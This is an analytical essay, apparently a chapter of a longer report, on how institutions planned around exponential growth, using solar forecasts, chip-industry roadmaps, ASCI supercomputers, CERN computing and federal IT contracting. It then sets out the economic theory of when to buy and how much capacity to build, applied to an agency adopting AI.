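In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts by 2024, which the world reached around January 2015. By the end of 2023 capacity was about 1,400 gigawatts. The world added more capacity in that year alone than the 2009 edition had projected for the whole period to 2030.

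The 2009 projection implied that solar capacity would grow by about 12% a year, doubling every six years. From 2009 to 2023, it grew by about 34% a year, doubling about every two years and four months. The agency's later projections started from updated capacity figures, but several again underestimated growth by assuming that the amount added each year would stay roughly flat.

The IEA argues that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario shows what would happen if governments kept to the policies they had already adopted or announced, partly to show them where those policies lead. This defence is fair, because a projection that assumes no new policies is bound to be low if governments keep adding them. Governments did add them, and China's support for solar manufacturing and construction was especially important.

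But policy was only one of the assumptions. In 2020 the agency's main scenario showed 43% more solar output in 2040 than the 2018 edition had, partly because new analysis found that developers could borrow more cheaply than the agency had thought, which lowered the calculated cost of solar power. The defence also doesn't help a utility that used the main scenario as a forecast. After several editions had projected too little solar, such a utility could have compared them with what had been built and added a faster case of its own.

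The effects of these projections on decisions are harder to trace than those of the high forecasts in the WPPSS case, which led to signed contracts. To establish similar harm, a researcher would have to show that a particular government or company relied on the IEA's figures when it approved a power station or delayed grid work. The low projections could even have encouraged some governments to support solar more generously, because they thought it would struggle without help.

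How much an institution can lose depends on what it promises. Suppose a government guarantees a fixed price for 20 years to everyone who installs solar panels, and budgets for capacity to grow by 12% a year. If capacity grows by 34% a year instead, after five years it will be about two and a half times what the government planned, and so will the yearly bill if output and prices per unit are as expected. A government that could change the price for new panels every six months would have much less to lose from the same forecast.

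## How planners worked with Moore's law

Computer buyers had to plan around exponential growth for decades. Microprocessor performance grew 1,000-fold in the 20 years before 2005, doubling about every two years (Zhang, 2022, *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*). Chip makers, the US nuclear weapons laboratories, the physics laboratory CERN and US federal agencies each planned around this growth differently.

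### The chip industry's shared roadmaps

A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials, most of which chip makers buy from other companies. These suppliers have to start work years ahead and time it well, because they will have no customers yet if they finish early and can hold up the whole industry if they finish late.

In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association tried to solve this problem by getting everyone to agree on dates. Gordon Moore chaired a three-day meeting in Texas, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked out what the industry would need over the next 15 years. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, describes how this became a regular exercise. National roadmaps followed in 1994 and 1997, and then an international series sponsored by industry associations in the US, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. By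 2001, 839 experts were contributing.

#### Setting the targets

A coordinating committee extended the industry's past trends to get a few headline figures, such as the size of the smallest features on a chip in each future year. Working groups then listed what their technologies would have to achieve to meet those figures. The 1992 roadmap also divided the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon, allowing 35% for lithography, which prints the circuit pattern, and 25% for metal wiring and etching.

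The headline figures showed what the industry would have to do to stay on trend, which was not always what the experts expected to happen. In 1994 the committee assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but they could not agree on how progress would slow, so the committee kept the old rate. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) gives another reason for this approach: the working groups tended to be too cautious when they set their own targets.

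#### Marking problems without a known solution

The roadmap's tables used colours to show how close the industry was to meeting each target. A white cell meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it. Yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required.

The experts expected the industry to reach some red targets eventually, perhaps late. They thought it would never reach others, either because progress would end or because engineers would find a way around the problem. The editors complained that some readers ignored the colours and treated every number as certain.

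In 1999 the red cells formed what the industry called a "Red Brick Wall", which could stop chips from shrinking by 2005. Two years later, the editors changed the possible date to 2003, because chips were shrinking faster than planned and would reach the unsolved problems sooner. The industry got past this wall, and Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that new generations were still arriving every two years. But clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. The red cells were therefore more useful for directing research money than for predicting when growth would end.

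The tax agency could mark its plan the same way. Any step that depends on AI resolving contradictory dates in a letter would stay red until a system had done this reliably on the agency's own files. The agency could then see how much of the plan relied on progress that had not happened yet.

#### Revising the dates

The industry published a full international roadmap every two years and an update in the years between. The 2001 edition gave targets for every year up to 2007, then only for 2010, 2013 and 2016. It linked its tables, so if a headline target moved forward by a year, the detailed requirements that depended on it moved too. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the American exercise cost about $1 million a year and admitted that a roadmap was out of date as soon as it was written.

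The table compares the dates in the 1994 roadmap with those in the 2001 edition. Sizes are in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, and each step roughly halves the area a circuit needs.

| Feature size | Date expected in 1994 | Date of production |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 |

Even the chip industry's own experts underestimated how fast their trend would continue. Their 1994 roadmap implied that about four times as many circuits would fit into the same area in 2001 as in 1995, but the real increase was about eightfold.

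In 1991 a workshop organised by the US government and an advisory committee examined whether American companies could reach 120 nm by 2000, roughly a generation ahead of schedule. Many in the industry thought this was technically possible but doubted it was worth the money. The 1992 roadmap put 120 nm in 2004, but the industry was producing 130 nm chips by 2001, so the workshop's more ambitious plan came closer to the actual pace than the roadmap did.

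The 2001 edition again predicted a slowdown, with a new generation every three years until 2016. Its editors said they would reconsider the next year whether the two-year pace might continue, and Flamm's evidence suggests that it did. Frequent revision kept the near-term dates useful even though the experts repeatedly expected a slowdown too early.

#### How far the forecast made itself true

People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the roadmaps could plausibly have helped make it one. If suppliers expect chip makers to want a new kind of machine in 2001, they build it for that year, and chip makers can then use it. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers partly funded by the government, set out after 1992 to shorten the time between chip generations from three years to two. The roadmap let its members find the parts most likely to cause a delay and work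 on those first.

Flamm found that progress sped up soon afterwards. Quality-adjusted prices of memory chips fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 48% a year from 1995 to 1999. For microprocessors, the yearly fall increased from 40% to 62%. But global competition was also growing, which would have given companies a reason to move faster even without a roadmap. Nobody can observe the same industry in the same years without the roadmap, so its separate effect is unknown.

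The dates are also evidence against the simplest version of the prophecy. If the forecast had just made itself true, the 130 nm generation would have arrived in 2004. Instead, companies tried to beat the published dates, as the 2001 editors noted. A company that only kept to the schedule risked reaching the market after its rivals. Some people in the industry called for a slower pace to improve profits, but no company could safely slow down alone.

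Mollick (2006) questions whether Moore's law was ever as accurate as its reputation suggests. The shared roadmap could not keep the trend going indefinitely. While the trend lasted, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year. But Flamm finds in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the prices of most high-volume chips later fell more slowly, and Zhang puts the more recent doubling time for transistor density at over three years.

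The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 19 in 2001 to four in 2016, according to HEXUS. Those four had their own roadmaps and were reluctant to share them. The 2015 edition of the international roadmap was the last, HPCwire reported.

### The weapons laboratories' fixed goal

The US nuclear weapons laboratories needed computers to improve faster than the industry's normal pace. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the laboratories had to use experiments and computer simulations to judge whether ageing weapons were still safe and reliable. In 1995 the Department of Energy founded the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), with the goal of having a computer that could perform 100 trillion calculations a second (100 teraflops) by 2004.

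The laboratories based the speed and the date on the work they had to do. Science & Technology Review's *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000) describes 100 teraflops as the minimum for simulating a complete nuclear explosion in three dimensions. By 2004, almost all the weapons would be at least 20 years old, their typical design life. Most of the scientists who had worked on real tests would have reached retirement age by then, and the department wanted them to check the simulations before they left.

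Moore's law alone would not have produced a 100-teraflop computer by the end of 2004. In April 1998 the fastest computer ran at 1.8 teraflops, according to Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998). If speed doubled every 18 to 24 months, the fastest machine would reach between 18 and 39 teraflops by that date. To reach 100, speed had to double about every 14 months.

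The laboratories made up the difference by connecting large numbers of ordinary commercial processors. The White machine had 8,192. The laboratories got the normal improvement in processors from the market and paid extra only for the connections, the software and the larger machines. This was still expensive. ASCI spent two dollars on software for every dollar on hardware, because many older weapons programs simulated only two dimensions and could not divide their work among thousands of processors. Livermore also planned an $89 million building for its later machines, with as much electrical power as a city of 15,000 homes.

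#### Targets and deliveries

ASCI bought a series of machines, each roughly three times as fast as the one before, instead of ordering a 100-teraflops computer in 1995. It chose the design of the last machine about two years before it was due.

| Machine | Planned peak speed (teraflops) | Delivered peak speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 by 1998 |
| Blue Pacific and Blue Mountain | 3 | 3 to 4 each, in 1998 |
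| White | 10 in mid-2000 | 12.3 |
| Q | 30 | 20 by 2003 |
| Purple | 100 in December 2004 | 111 in 2005 |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Facts on ASCI Purple* gives Purple's contractual delivery date as December 2004, and Tech Monitor reports that the finished system reached 111 teraflops, ten more than the contract required. The laboratories therefore met the speed goal they had set a decade earlier, about a year late. Purple reached 60.5 teraflops, with most of the machine running, on a standard test that measures useful work better than theoretical peak speed does.

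The laboratories ordered a second machine as well as Purple for the middle of the decade. Tech Monitor reported when IBM won the contract that the $290 million price also covered Blue Gene/L, a more specialised machine with a planned speed of 360 teraflops. If one machine had failed or arrived late, the laboratories would still have had the other, although the two were suited to different work.

Whether ASCI met its targets also depends on which document one uses. A slide in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ASCI Computing Systems Roadmap* shows a goal of only 60 teraflops for 2004. In *Delivering Insight*, a history that Livermore commissioned, Larzelere (2009) concludes that ASCI had achieved all its major goals by its tenth anniversary in 2005.

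GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999) had been much more critical halfway through the program. ASCI had hundreds of milestones, but so few had defined criteria for success that GAO often could not tell whether ASCI had met them. Suppliers had delivered most of the hardware on time, but some had not passed acceptance tests. The estimated cost for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. GAO attributed part of the increase to the shift from experiments to simulation and part to poor estimating.

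ASCI could define progress more clearly by naming a simulation to complete by a set date. Such a milestone is a much better measure of a computer's usefulness than its peak speed. In 1996 the programme promised that by the end of 1999 it would simulate, in three dimensions, the explosion of a weapon's primary, the part that triggers the rest. Livermore did this in November 1999, in a calculation that ran for more than 20 days on Blue Pacific. The same work would have taken 30 years on a desktop computer.

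#### Unused capacity

While ASCI was buying faster machines, the Department of Energy was not fully using those it had. GAO found in 1998 that the department's 42 supercomputers ran at an average of 59% of capacity while the department planned to buy five more within two years (Nextgov, *GAO*, 1998).

This was a good reason to examine the purchases, but it did not prove that the new machines were unnecessary. A very large simulation needs a computer big enough to run it, and spare time on several smaller ones cannot replace that. To decide whether the department was overbuying, the auditors would have needed to know how many jobs were too big for the existing machines. An institution that buys AI faces the same question when staff leave much of a subscription unused but still ask for a more capable model.

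### CERN's flat budgets

In the mid-1990s, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had to plan computing for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which had not yet been built. The LHC would produce far more data than earlier experiments, and planners needed to know what processors and storage would cost about ten years later. CERN had specialists review the trends in 1996, 1999 and 2002, in a series of reports called PASTA. Each review updated the price forecasts while there was still time to change the plan.

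CERN and its partners also bought late. They built smaller test systems first and left most purchases until the last few years before the collider started. CERN originally expected to start it in 2005, but the first beam circulated in September 2008. If CERN had filled its computer rooms for 2005, much of the equipment would have been nearing replacement before it processed any collisions.

When CERN did buy computers, it asked suppliers for a total amount of computing power, measured with test programs that resembled its own work. A supplier could offer any suitable processor that provided the required power at a good price, so CERN did not have to predict years ahead which company would make the best chips.

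Once the LHC was running, the institutions that paid for its computing generally kept their budgets flat and expected cheaper hardware to provide the growth. In the mid-2010s, planners commonly assumed that a constant budget would support about 20% more capacity each year. As prices fell more slowly, the experiments began to plan for annual gains of 10% to 20%.

The difference adds up over the life of a large experiment. In ten years, capacity grows 6.2-fold at 20% a year but only 2.6-fold at 10%, so the physicists would have 42% of the computing power they had planned for. This became a serious concern for the upgraded LHC, which will produce much more data.

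The university libraries that had relied on falling disk prices could do little about a similar shortfall, but the physicists could reduce how much computing each collision required. The CMS experiment introduced a very compact data format for common analyses, ALICE moved much of its processing to graphics chips, and ATLAS developed faster simulations. This work took years, so it could help only because the planners had noticed the smaller yearly gain well before the upgrade.

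### Modular contracting in the US government

Most US agencies bought computers much less flexibly. In October 1994 Senator William Cohen published *Computer Chaos*, a report on failed federal computer purchases. It criticised agencies for attempting very large projects all at once, through a buying process so slow that the technology could be obsolete by the time it arrived.

Congress responded with the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, which ended the General Services Administration's central control over computer purchases and made each agency responsible for its own. The act also encouraged *modular contracting*, in which an agency buys a large system as a series of smaller parts. Each part has to follow common standards so that it works with the others, whoever makes them.

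The act set time limits for each part. An agency should award the contract within 180 days of requesting offers, and consider cancelling the purchase if it couldn't. The supplier should deliver within 18 months of that request. At the pace of Moore's law, the technology on sale would improve by a factor of 1.7 to 2 over those 18 months, so a part would still be reasonably modern on delivery. But agencies only had to follow these rules as far as practicable, which left them considerable freedom to continue as before.

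The Department of Energy exempted scientific computers, including ASCI's, from the normal review of technology purchases. GAO concluded that this did not provide the independent oversight that the Clinger-Cohen Act envisioned. The department replied that ASCI already received high-level attention and needed some flexibility in its budget to take advantage of changes in the computer industry. GAO accepted the need for flexibility but did not think it justified weak oversight of a programme costing over $5 billion.

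Later audits suggest that buying technology in parts spread slowly. By 2012 the White House's budget office wanted major technology projects to deliver something usable every six months. In 2014, when the law had been in force for 18 years, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 89 technology investments at five large departments. Almost three-quarters had no plan to deliver something usable every six months, and fewer than half planned to do so even every 12 months.

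Agencies reported more progress in a 2016 review, saying that 64% of 469 active software projects planned to deliver usable functions every six months. The two reviews covered different projects, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. They also counted plans for frequent delivery, which are only indirect evidence of whether modular contracting produced better or cheaper systems. The reviews show most clearly that an agency can be legally required to buy in parts and still keep running large, slow projects.

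### The habits they shared

Moore's law gave these institutions a reason to buy late, because they got more for their money every year they waited. CERN did this most consistently. ASCI could not simply wait, since the weapons were ageing and the experienced designers were leaving, but it did put off choosing the later machines. An institution has to weigh the gain from waiting against the work it can't do in the meantime, which is the subject of the theory of when to buy.

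ASCI's series of machines and the Clinger-Cohen Act's modules both relied on *buying in parts*. A mistake in one purchase affects only that part, and the buyer can learn from it before the next. Los Alamos got 20 teraflops from the Q machine instead of 30, but Livermore could still order Purple. Buying in parts costs more when the parts don't fit together, and ASCI's large software bill shows how much work it can take to make them fit.

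CERN avoided choosing particular processors too early by *specifying what the equipment had to do*. The tax agency could similarly ask for a system that answers a sample of its letters with fewer than one mistake in a hundred, and let suppliers decide which AI model to use. The agency would have to keep the sample up to date and hidden from suppliers, who could otherwise tune their systems to it.

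The chip makers revised their forecasts on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything seemed wrong, and CERN reviewed its technology forecasts every three years before the main purchases. A fixed schedule is particularly useful when a slowdown would be hard to see in the data, because planners can reopen the plan without first proving that the trend has changed. The chip makers and CERN also still had purchases they could change. A review is much less useful to an agency that has already signed a contract for the whole system.

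### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI capability is growing too quickly for the yearly updates that chip planners used. Chip performance doubled about every two years, so it improved by about 41% between updates. METR's time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196.5 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 88.6 days. To limit growth between reviews to 41%, an institution would have to hold a review about every three months at the slower rate and every six weeks at the faster one.

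Few large organisations can rewrite their plans that often. Sarma and colleagues argue that even yearly assessments would be too slow if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend setting a *trigger*, an observation named in advance that starts a decision or a review. One of their examples is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. An institution could keep its yearly review and add a few triggers for changes that can't wait.

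The 18-month limit in the Clinger-Cohen Act has the same problem. Even at METR's slower rate, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that time. An agency could receive every part on schedule and still end up with systems designed around abilities that AI had long since surpassed.

Moore's law was also steadier than AI progress, though prices fell less evenly than transistor counts rose. By Flamm's figures, the price of memory would take about eight years to halve at the pace of the early 1990s, but only about one year at the pace of the late 1990s. A university that used the earlier rate to plan a purchase in 1999 would have badly misjudged the price. Still, the industry had decades of data on transistor counts and prices. The AI record is much shorter, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years of release. A planner may therefore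 have to change measures partway through a procurement.

Chip makers could publish shared dates partly because a US law gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust rules. Their suppliers worked towards those dates. AI companies have no comparable public roadmap of which abilities should arrive in which year and which problems remain unsolved. Buyers must estimate the trend from outside, often without the companies' best evidence, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

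Finally, Moore's law was a better guide to what buyers needed than METR's time horizon is. Before the mid-2000s, a faster processor usually ran the same program in less time, and CERN could measure the gain with programs much like its own. The ASCI laboratories still had to rewrite their software before thousands of processors were much use. A longer time horizon on METR's software tasks is an even weaker guide to how well a model would handle the tax agency's letters, so the agency would have to repeat its own tests before each purchase.

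## The theory of when to buy and how much to build

CERN got more for its money by buying most of its computers late. Economists and operations researchers have worked out short formulas for how long to wait and how much to build then, but some of the assumptions behind these formulas don't hold for AI.

### Waiting before a long computation

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* whether someone with a very long calculation should start now or wait for a faster computer. The paper is partly a joke and took two days to write, but its mathematics is sound.

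Suppose the job would take *T* months on today's machine, and the speed of new computers doubles every *d* months. Someone who waits *t* months, then buys a computer and runs the job, finishes after

*t* + *T* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

months. The finish comes earliest when one more month of waiting would shorten the run by exactly one month. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*t* = (*d* / ln 2) × ln(*T* × ln 2 / *d*)

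where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69. The answer is positive only if *T* is longer than *d*/ln 2, which is 26 months when *d* is 18. Anyone with a shorter job should start at once. Anyone with a longer job should wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months.

| Job on today's machine | Best wait | Finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | 24 months | None |
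| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months | 54 months |

Waiting saves little time on jobs not far above the threshold, and the saving depends on the forecast. If speed turned out to double every 36 months instead of every 18, someone with the 41-month job who waited a year would finish three or four months later than if they had started at once. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, framed the same calculation as a race between two research groups. He concluded that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years.

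#### The same calculation for training AI

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied this reasoning to AI developers. A developer who wants as much computing as possible from a fixed budget by a fixed deadline can start early and compute for longer, or start late on better hardware. If the computing a dollar buys grows at a continuous annual rate *g*, the best run lasts 1/*g* years. This is the 26-month threshold in another form, because *g* equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time.

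With better hardware as the only reason to wait, the longest sensible training run was 3.6 years. Including better algorithms as well cut the limit to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the estimate, with hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Developers do not seem to choose their dates this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a student project with mentors from Epoch AI, examined 95 training runs. None lasted more than six months, which is consistent with most of the limits. But the average run used chips that were two and a half years old and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Developers can also keep using the chips after a run ends, and they lose attention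 and market share if they release late. The formula leaves out these factors, so it is better for judging which runs would be wasteful than for predicting when developers will start a run.

It also applies poorly to rented computers. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a renter can wait until just before the deadline and then use many machines for a short time. Most public bodies that buy AI as an online service are in the renter's position.

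#### Why a time horizon doesn't fit the formula

If *d* were METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, the threshold would be about six months, and an institution would postpone every project longer than that.

This would be a mistake, because a time horizon doesn't measure speed. A computer that is twice as fast finishes any job in half the time, and a slow computer still finishes eventually. But an AI system whose horizon is too short for a task usually fails at it, however long it runs.

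The effect of a longer horizon also depends on the length of the task. On the simple success curve used earlier, with *b* = 1, doubling the horizon from two hours to four would cut the share of half-hour letters that clerks have to redo from 20% to 11%. For eight-hour cases the share would fall only from 80% to 67%. Someone would still have to check every answer in both groups, and a longer horizon does not make checking faster.

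The tax agency can still compare when its clerks would finish the work with when a future system would. Suppose the clerks need four years to clear a backlog of letters, and the system would need six months. Waiting for the system is faster if it arrives in one year, but if it arrives in three years and nine months, the clerks would finish first. The agency may not have to choose, because the clerks can start now and hand over the remaining letters when the system arrives, without any finished work having to be redone.

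### Buying something that keeps getting cheaper

The waiting calculation suits a job that is useful only when it is finished. Most equipment is useful every year its owner has it, so a buyer who waits also loses the benefits of having it in the meantime.

Suppose an asset costs *P*, the price falls at a continuous rate *g*, the interest rate is *r*, and the asset would bring a benefit *b* every year from the day of purchase. For simplicity, let it last forever. The benefits are then worth *b*/*r* on the day of purchase, and a purchase after *t* years has a present value of

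e^(−*rt*) × (*b*/*r* − *P*e^(−*gt*))

where *P* is today's price. The derivative is positive, meaning that waiting pays, as long as (*r* + *g*) times the price at that moment is more than *b*. The buyer should therefore buy once

*b* ≥ (*r* + *g*) × *P*

Waiting a little longer saves interest at the rate *rP* and avoids a loss in value at the rate *gP*, but costs *b*.

If the price halves every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.69. At 5% interest, *r* + *g* is 0.74, so the yearly benefit must reach 74% of the price. The purchase then pays for itself in 1/0.74 years, or about 16 months.

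| Fall in price | *r* + *g* at 5% interest | Longest acceptable payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 26% a year (Epoch AI's rate for hardware) | 0.35 | 34 months |
| 50% a year | 0.74 | 16 months |
| 75% a year (Epoch AI's rates for hardware and algorithms together) | 1.45 | 8 months |

The last row describes the cost of training a model of given ability, which may fall faster than the prices that customers pay.

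#### Why the wait comes to an end

Buying eventually makes sense, even though a cheaper version is always a year away. As the price falls, waiting another year saves less, but the buyer still loses as much by going without.

Suppose the tax agency could buy a system for $1 million that would save $200,000 a year, and the price halves every year. Waiting one year would cut the price by $500,000, far more than the $200,000 in savings the agency would lose. After about 23 months the price would be $269,000. Waiting another year would then save about $135,000 on the price and $13,000 in interest, but the agency would lose another $200,000 in savings, so it should buy. Waiting those 23 months instead of buying at once would leave the agency about $390,000 better off in today's money.

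The assumption that the system lasts forever has only a small effect. If the agency had to replace it every three years, the acceptable payback would shorten from 16 months to about 14, because each replacement would cost an eighth as much as the one before. The price forecast matters more, because if the price is rising, as hard disk prices have been, waiting will not get the agency a cheaper system.

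#### Applying the rule to AI

Much of what an institution spends on an AI system goes on preparing data, changing routines and training staff. These costs consist largely of wages, which don't halve every year. Only the part with a falling price, here called *H*, gives a reason to wait for a lower one. If the rest costs *I*, the condition becomes

*b* ≥ (*r* + *g*) × *H* + *r* × *I*

Suppose $400,000 of the agency's $1 million is for equipment that halves in price each year and $600,000 is for adapting its own work. The agency should buy once the system would save it $327,000 a year. If the whole $1 million were halving each year, it should wait until the savings reached $743,000 a year. An institution that looks only at the falling price of AI will therefore tend to wait too long.

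An agency that pays monthly has even less reason to wait, because it gets each price cut as it comes. It loses this advantage if it signs a long contract at a fixed price. If the market price halves once a year, a five-year contract at the first year's price costs about 2.6 times as much as five successive one-year contracts.

### How far ahead to build

A utility or a university sometimes has to decide both when to build a facility and how large to make it. Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, asked how much spare capacity to include in a new pipeline, steel plant or motorway. A large plant usually costs less per unit of capacity than a small one, which favours building far ahead of demand, but interest on the money tied up in unused capacity favours building little.

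In the simplest version, demand grows by the same amount *D* every year and the owner has to meet all of it. A plant that covers the next *x* years of growth costs *k*(*xD*)^*a*, where *k* is a constant and *a* is below 1 if large plants are cheaper per unit. When it is full, the owner builds another. The cost of all the plants together, in today's money, is

*k*(*xD*)^*a* / (1 − e^(−*rx*))

which is lowest when

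*rx* / (e^(*rx*) − 1) = *a*

The best interval between plants does not depend on how fast demand grows (*D*), so a utility with fast-growing demand should build bigger plants than one with slow-growing demand, but just as often. If *a* is 0.7, doubling the size of a plant raises its cost by 62%, and at 5% interest each plant should cover about 13.5 years of growth.

Snow (1975), in *Investment Cost Minimization for Communications Satellite Capacity*, noted that this kind of model assumes static technology. Falling prices change the answer greatly. If the price of a plant falls at rate *g*, *r* + *g* replaces *r* in the condition, as in the rule for when to buy.

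| Cost of doubling a plant's size | Steady prices | Prices fall 26% a year | Prices fall 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% more (*a* = 0.7) | 13.5 years ahead | 23 months | 11 months |
| 74% more (*a* = 0.8) | 8.6 years ahead | 15 months | 7 months |
| 87% more (*a* = 0.9) | 4.1 years ahead | 7 months | 3 months |
| 100% more (*a* = 1) | Nothing ahead | Nothing ahead | Nothing ahead |

An institution that can add AI subscriptions one at a time, at the same price each, is in the bottom row and has no reason to buy any before it needs them. A university that builds its own computer room is higher up the table. It might build enough space and power supply for many years, because their prices don't fall the way chip prices do, but buy only enough equipment for a year or two at a time.

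#### When demand grows exponentially

T. N. Srinivasan extended the model in 1967 to demand that grows by a constant percentage. He found that the owner should still build at equal intervals, but that each plant should be larger than the last by a constant factor. With demand growing at a continuous 3% a year, *a* = 0.7 and 5% interest, the best interval is about 12 years, and each plant should be 44% larger than the one before.

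This result holds only if the total cost of all future plants, in today's money, is finite, and AI is growing too fast for that. Because the plants keep getting bigger and more expensive, interest has to discount their costs faster than those costs grow. In this example, demand has to grow by less than about 7% a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running AI agents 4.6-fold. At 2.6-fold growth with *a* = 0.7, a plant would cost almost twice as much as one built a year earlier. Even if hardware prices fell by 26% a year, it would still cost about 45% more, so the total cost would grow without limit and the formula would give no best interval.

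That growth can't last for long. Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. Five more years at that pace would bring it to about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the United States now produces. A planner therefore has to include an end to the growth, or at least a date beyond which the plan isn't meant to hold. *A Note on the Deterministic Capacity Problem* covers demand that grows at a decreasing rate, which is a better starting point if AI use levels off.

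#### Lead times

These formulas treat construction as instant. When construction takes time, the owner has to start while there is still spare capacity. *Capacity Expansion for Random Exponential Demand Growth with Lead Times* derives a simple rule in which the owner starts each expansion when demand reaches a fixed share of total capacity, including capacity already on order.

Without uncertainty, and with no shortages allowed, that share is one divided by the factor by which demand grows over the lead time. A utility whose demand grows 3% a year and whose power stations take eight years to build should order the next one when demand reaches 79% of its existing and ordered capacity. An AI company whose demand grows 2.6-fold a year and whose data centres take two years would have to order when demand reached 15%, and if growth then stopped, most of its existing and ordered capacity would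 go unused. *The Effect of Technological Improvement on Capacity Expansion for Uncertain Exponential Demand* (Pak and Pornsalnuwat, 2004) combines exponential demand, lead times and falling costs in one model, which had to be optimised numerically.

### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

So far the buyer has known every growth rate. When growth is uncertain, waiting also has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until the buyer knows more. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, trace it to uncertainty, the chance to invest later, and costs that the buyer can't recover.

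Suppose the tax agency can buy a system for $1 million, with no refund. The system is equally likely to handle the agency's letters well, which would make it worth $2 million in total, or poorly, which would make it worth $400,000. The average is $1.2 million, so buying now gains $200,000 on average, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the purchase.

Now suppose other agencies' experience will settle the question within a year. If the agency waits, it will buy only in the good case. Its expected gain, at 5% interest, is half of $1 million divided by 1.05, or $476,000. Waiting is therefore worth $276,000 more than buying now.

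A right to return the system has a similar effect. If the agency could get $900,000 back after a year, buying now would gain about $430,000 on average, almost as much as waiting. Dixit and Pindyck describe the chance to buy later as an option that favours delay, and the chance to sell back as a separate option that favours acting now. An agency that can negotiate a cheap way out of its contract has less need to wait for better evidence.

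The example depends on information arriving whether or not the agency buys. It also requires a probability for each outcome. Institutions planning for AI often can't agree on those probabilities, so they may need a different decision method.

#### When uncertainty is a reason to build sooner

Whether uncertainty should make an institution wait, as people often conclude from option value, depends on the lead time. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) showed this in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* by modelling an electric utility whose demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year and which pays for both idle capacity and shortages.

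When a plant took one year to build, greater uncertainty about demand delayed construction. Raising the standard deviation of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts put off the next plant by about a year and increased the interval between plants from 2.6 to 3.6 years. When a plant took eight years to build, the same change brought construction slightly forward. A utility that can build quickly can respond to a surge in demand, so its main risk is having capacity it doesn't need. If building takes eight years, waiting also exposes the utility to a long shortage, and the two risks roughly cancel out.

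Another reason to start early is that surprises in the same direction can come in runs. Ryan found in *Capacity expansion with lead times and autocorrelated random demand* that when unusually high demand tends to be followed by more of it, an owner whose capacity takes time to build should expand sooner, and that ignoring the pattern can cause large errors. Farmer and Lafond found similar runs of good and bad years in technology costs.

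Two papers seem to disagree about whether uncertain demand calls for larger or smaller plants. *Capacity expansion under stochastic demands* (1992) shows that uncertainty in demand acts like a lower interest rate. In the example with steady prices, a rate of 4% instead of 5% would lengthen the interval between new plants from 13 and a half years to about 17, so each plant would be bigger. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, a firm that can't undo its investment should hold much less capacity when demand is even moderately uncertain. The main difference is that the owner in the first paper must meet all demand, as a utility must, while the firm in the second can leave some customers unserved if serving them isn't profitable. A tax agency that has to answer every letter is closer to the utility, though it can let letters wait for a while.

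### What an institution learns by buying early

The main objection to the advice to wait is that an institution learns by using a technology. Its staff find out which tasks the system gets wrong and which routines need to change, and waiting for a lower price delays that knowledge. The nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, would still have had to rewrite their programs if they had waited for cheaper processors.

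The rule for falling prices can include this. If a year of use also gives the staff skills worth *s*, the institution should buy once

*b* + *s* ≥ (*r* + *g*) × *P*

The value of *s* depends on how long the skills remain useful. The $1 million system in the earlier example would save $200,000 a year, and its price halves every year. Suppose each year of experience teaches the staff skills that save another $50,000 a year. If those skills last forever, they are worth $1 million at 5% interest, and the agency should buy the system today. If they lose half their value every year because the AI systems keep changing, they are worth only about $67,000, and the agency should wait about 18 months instead of 23.

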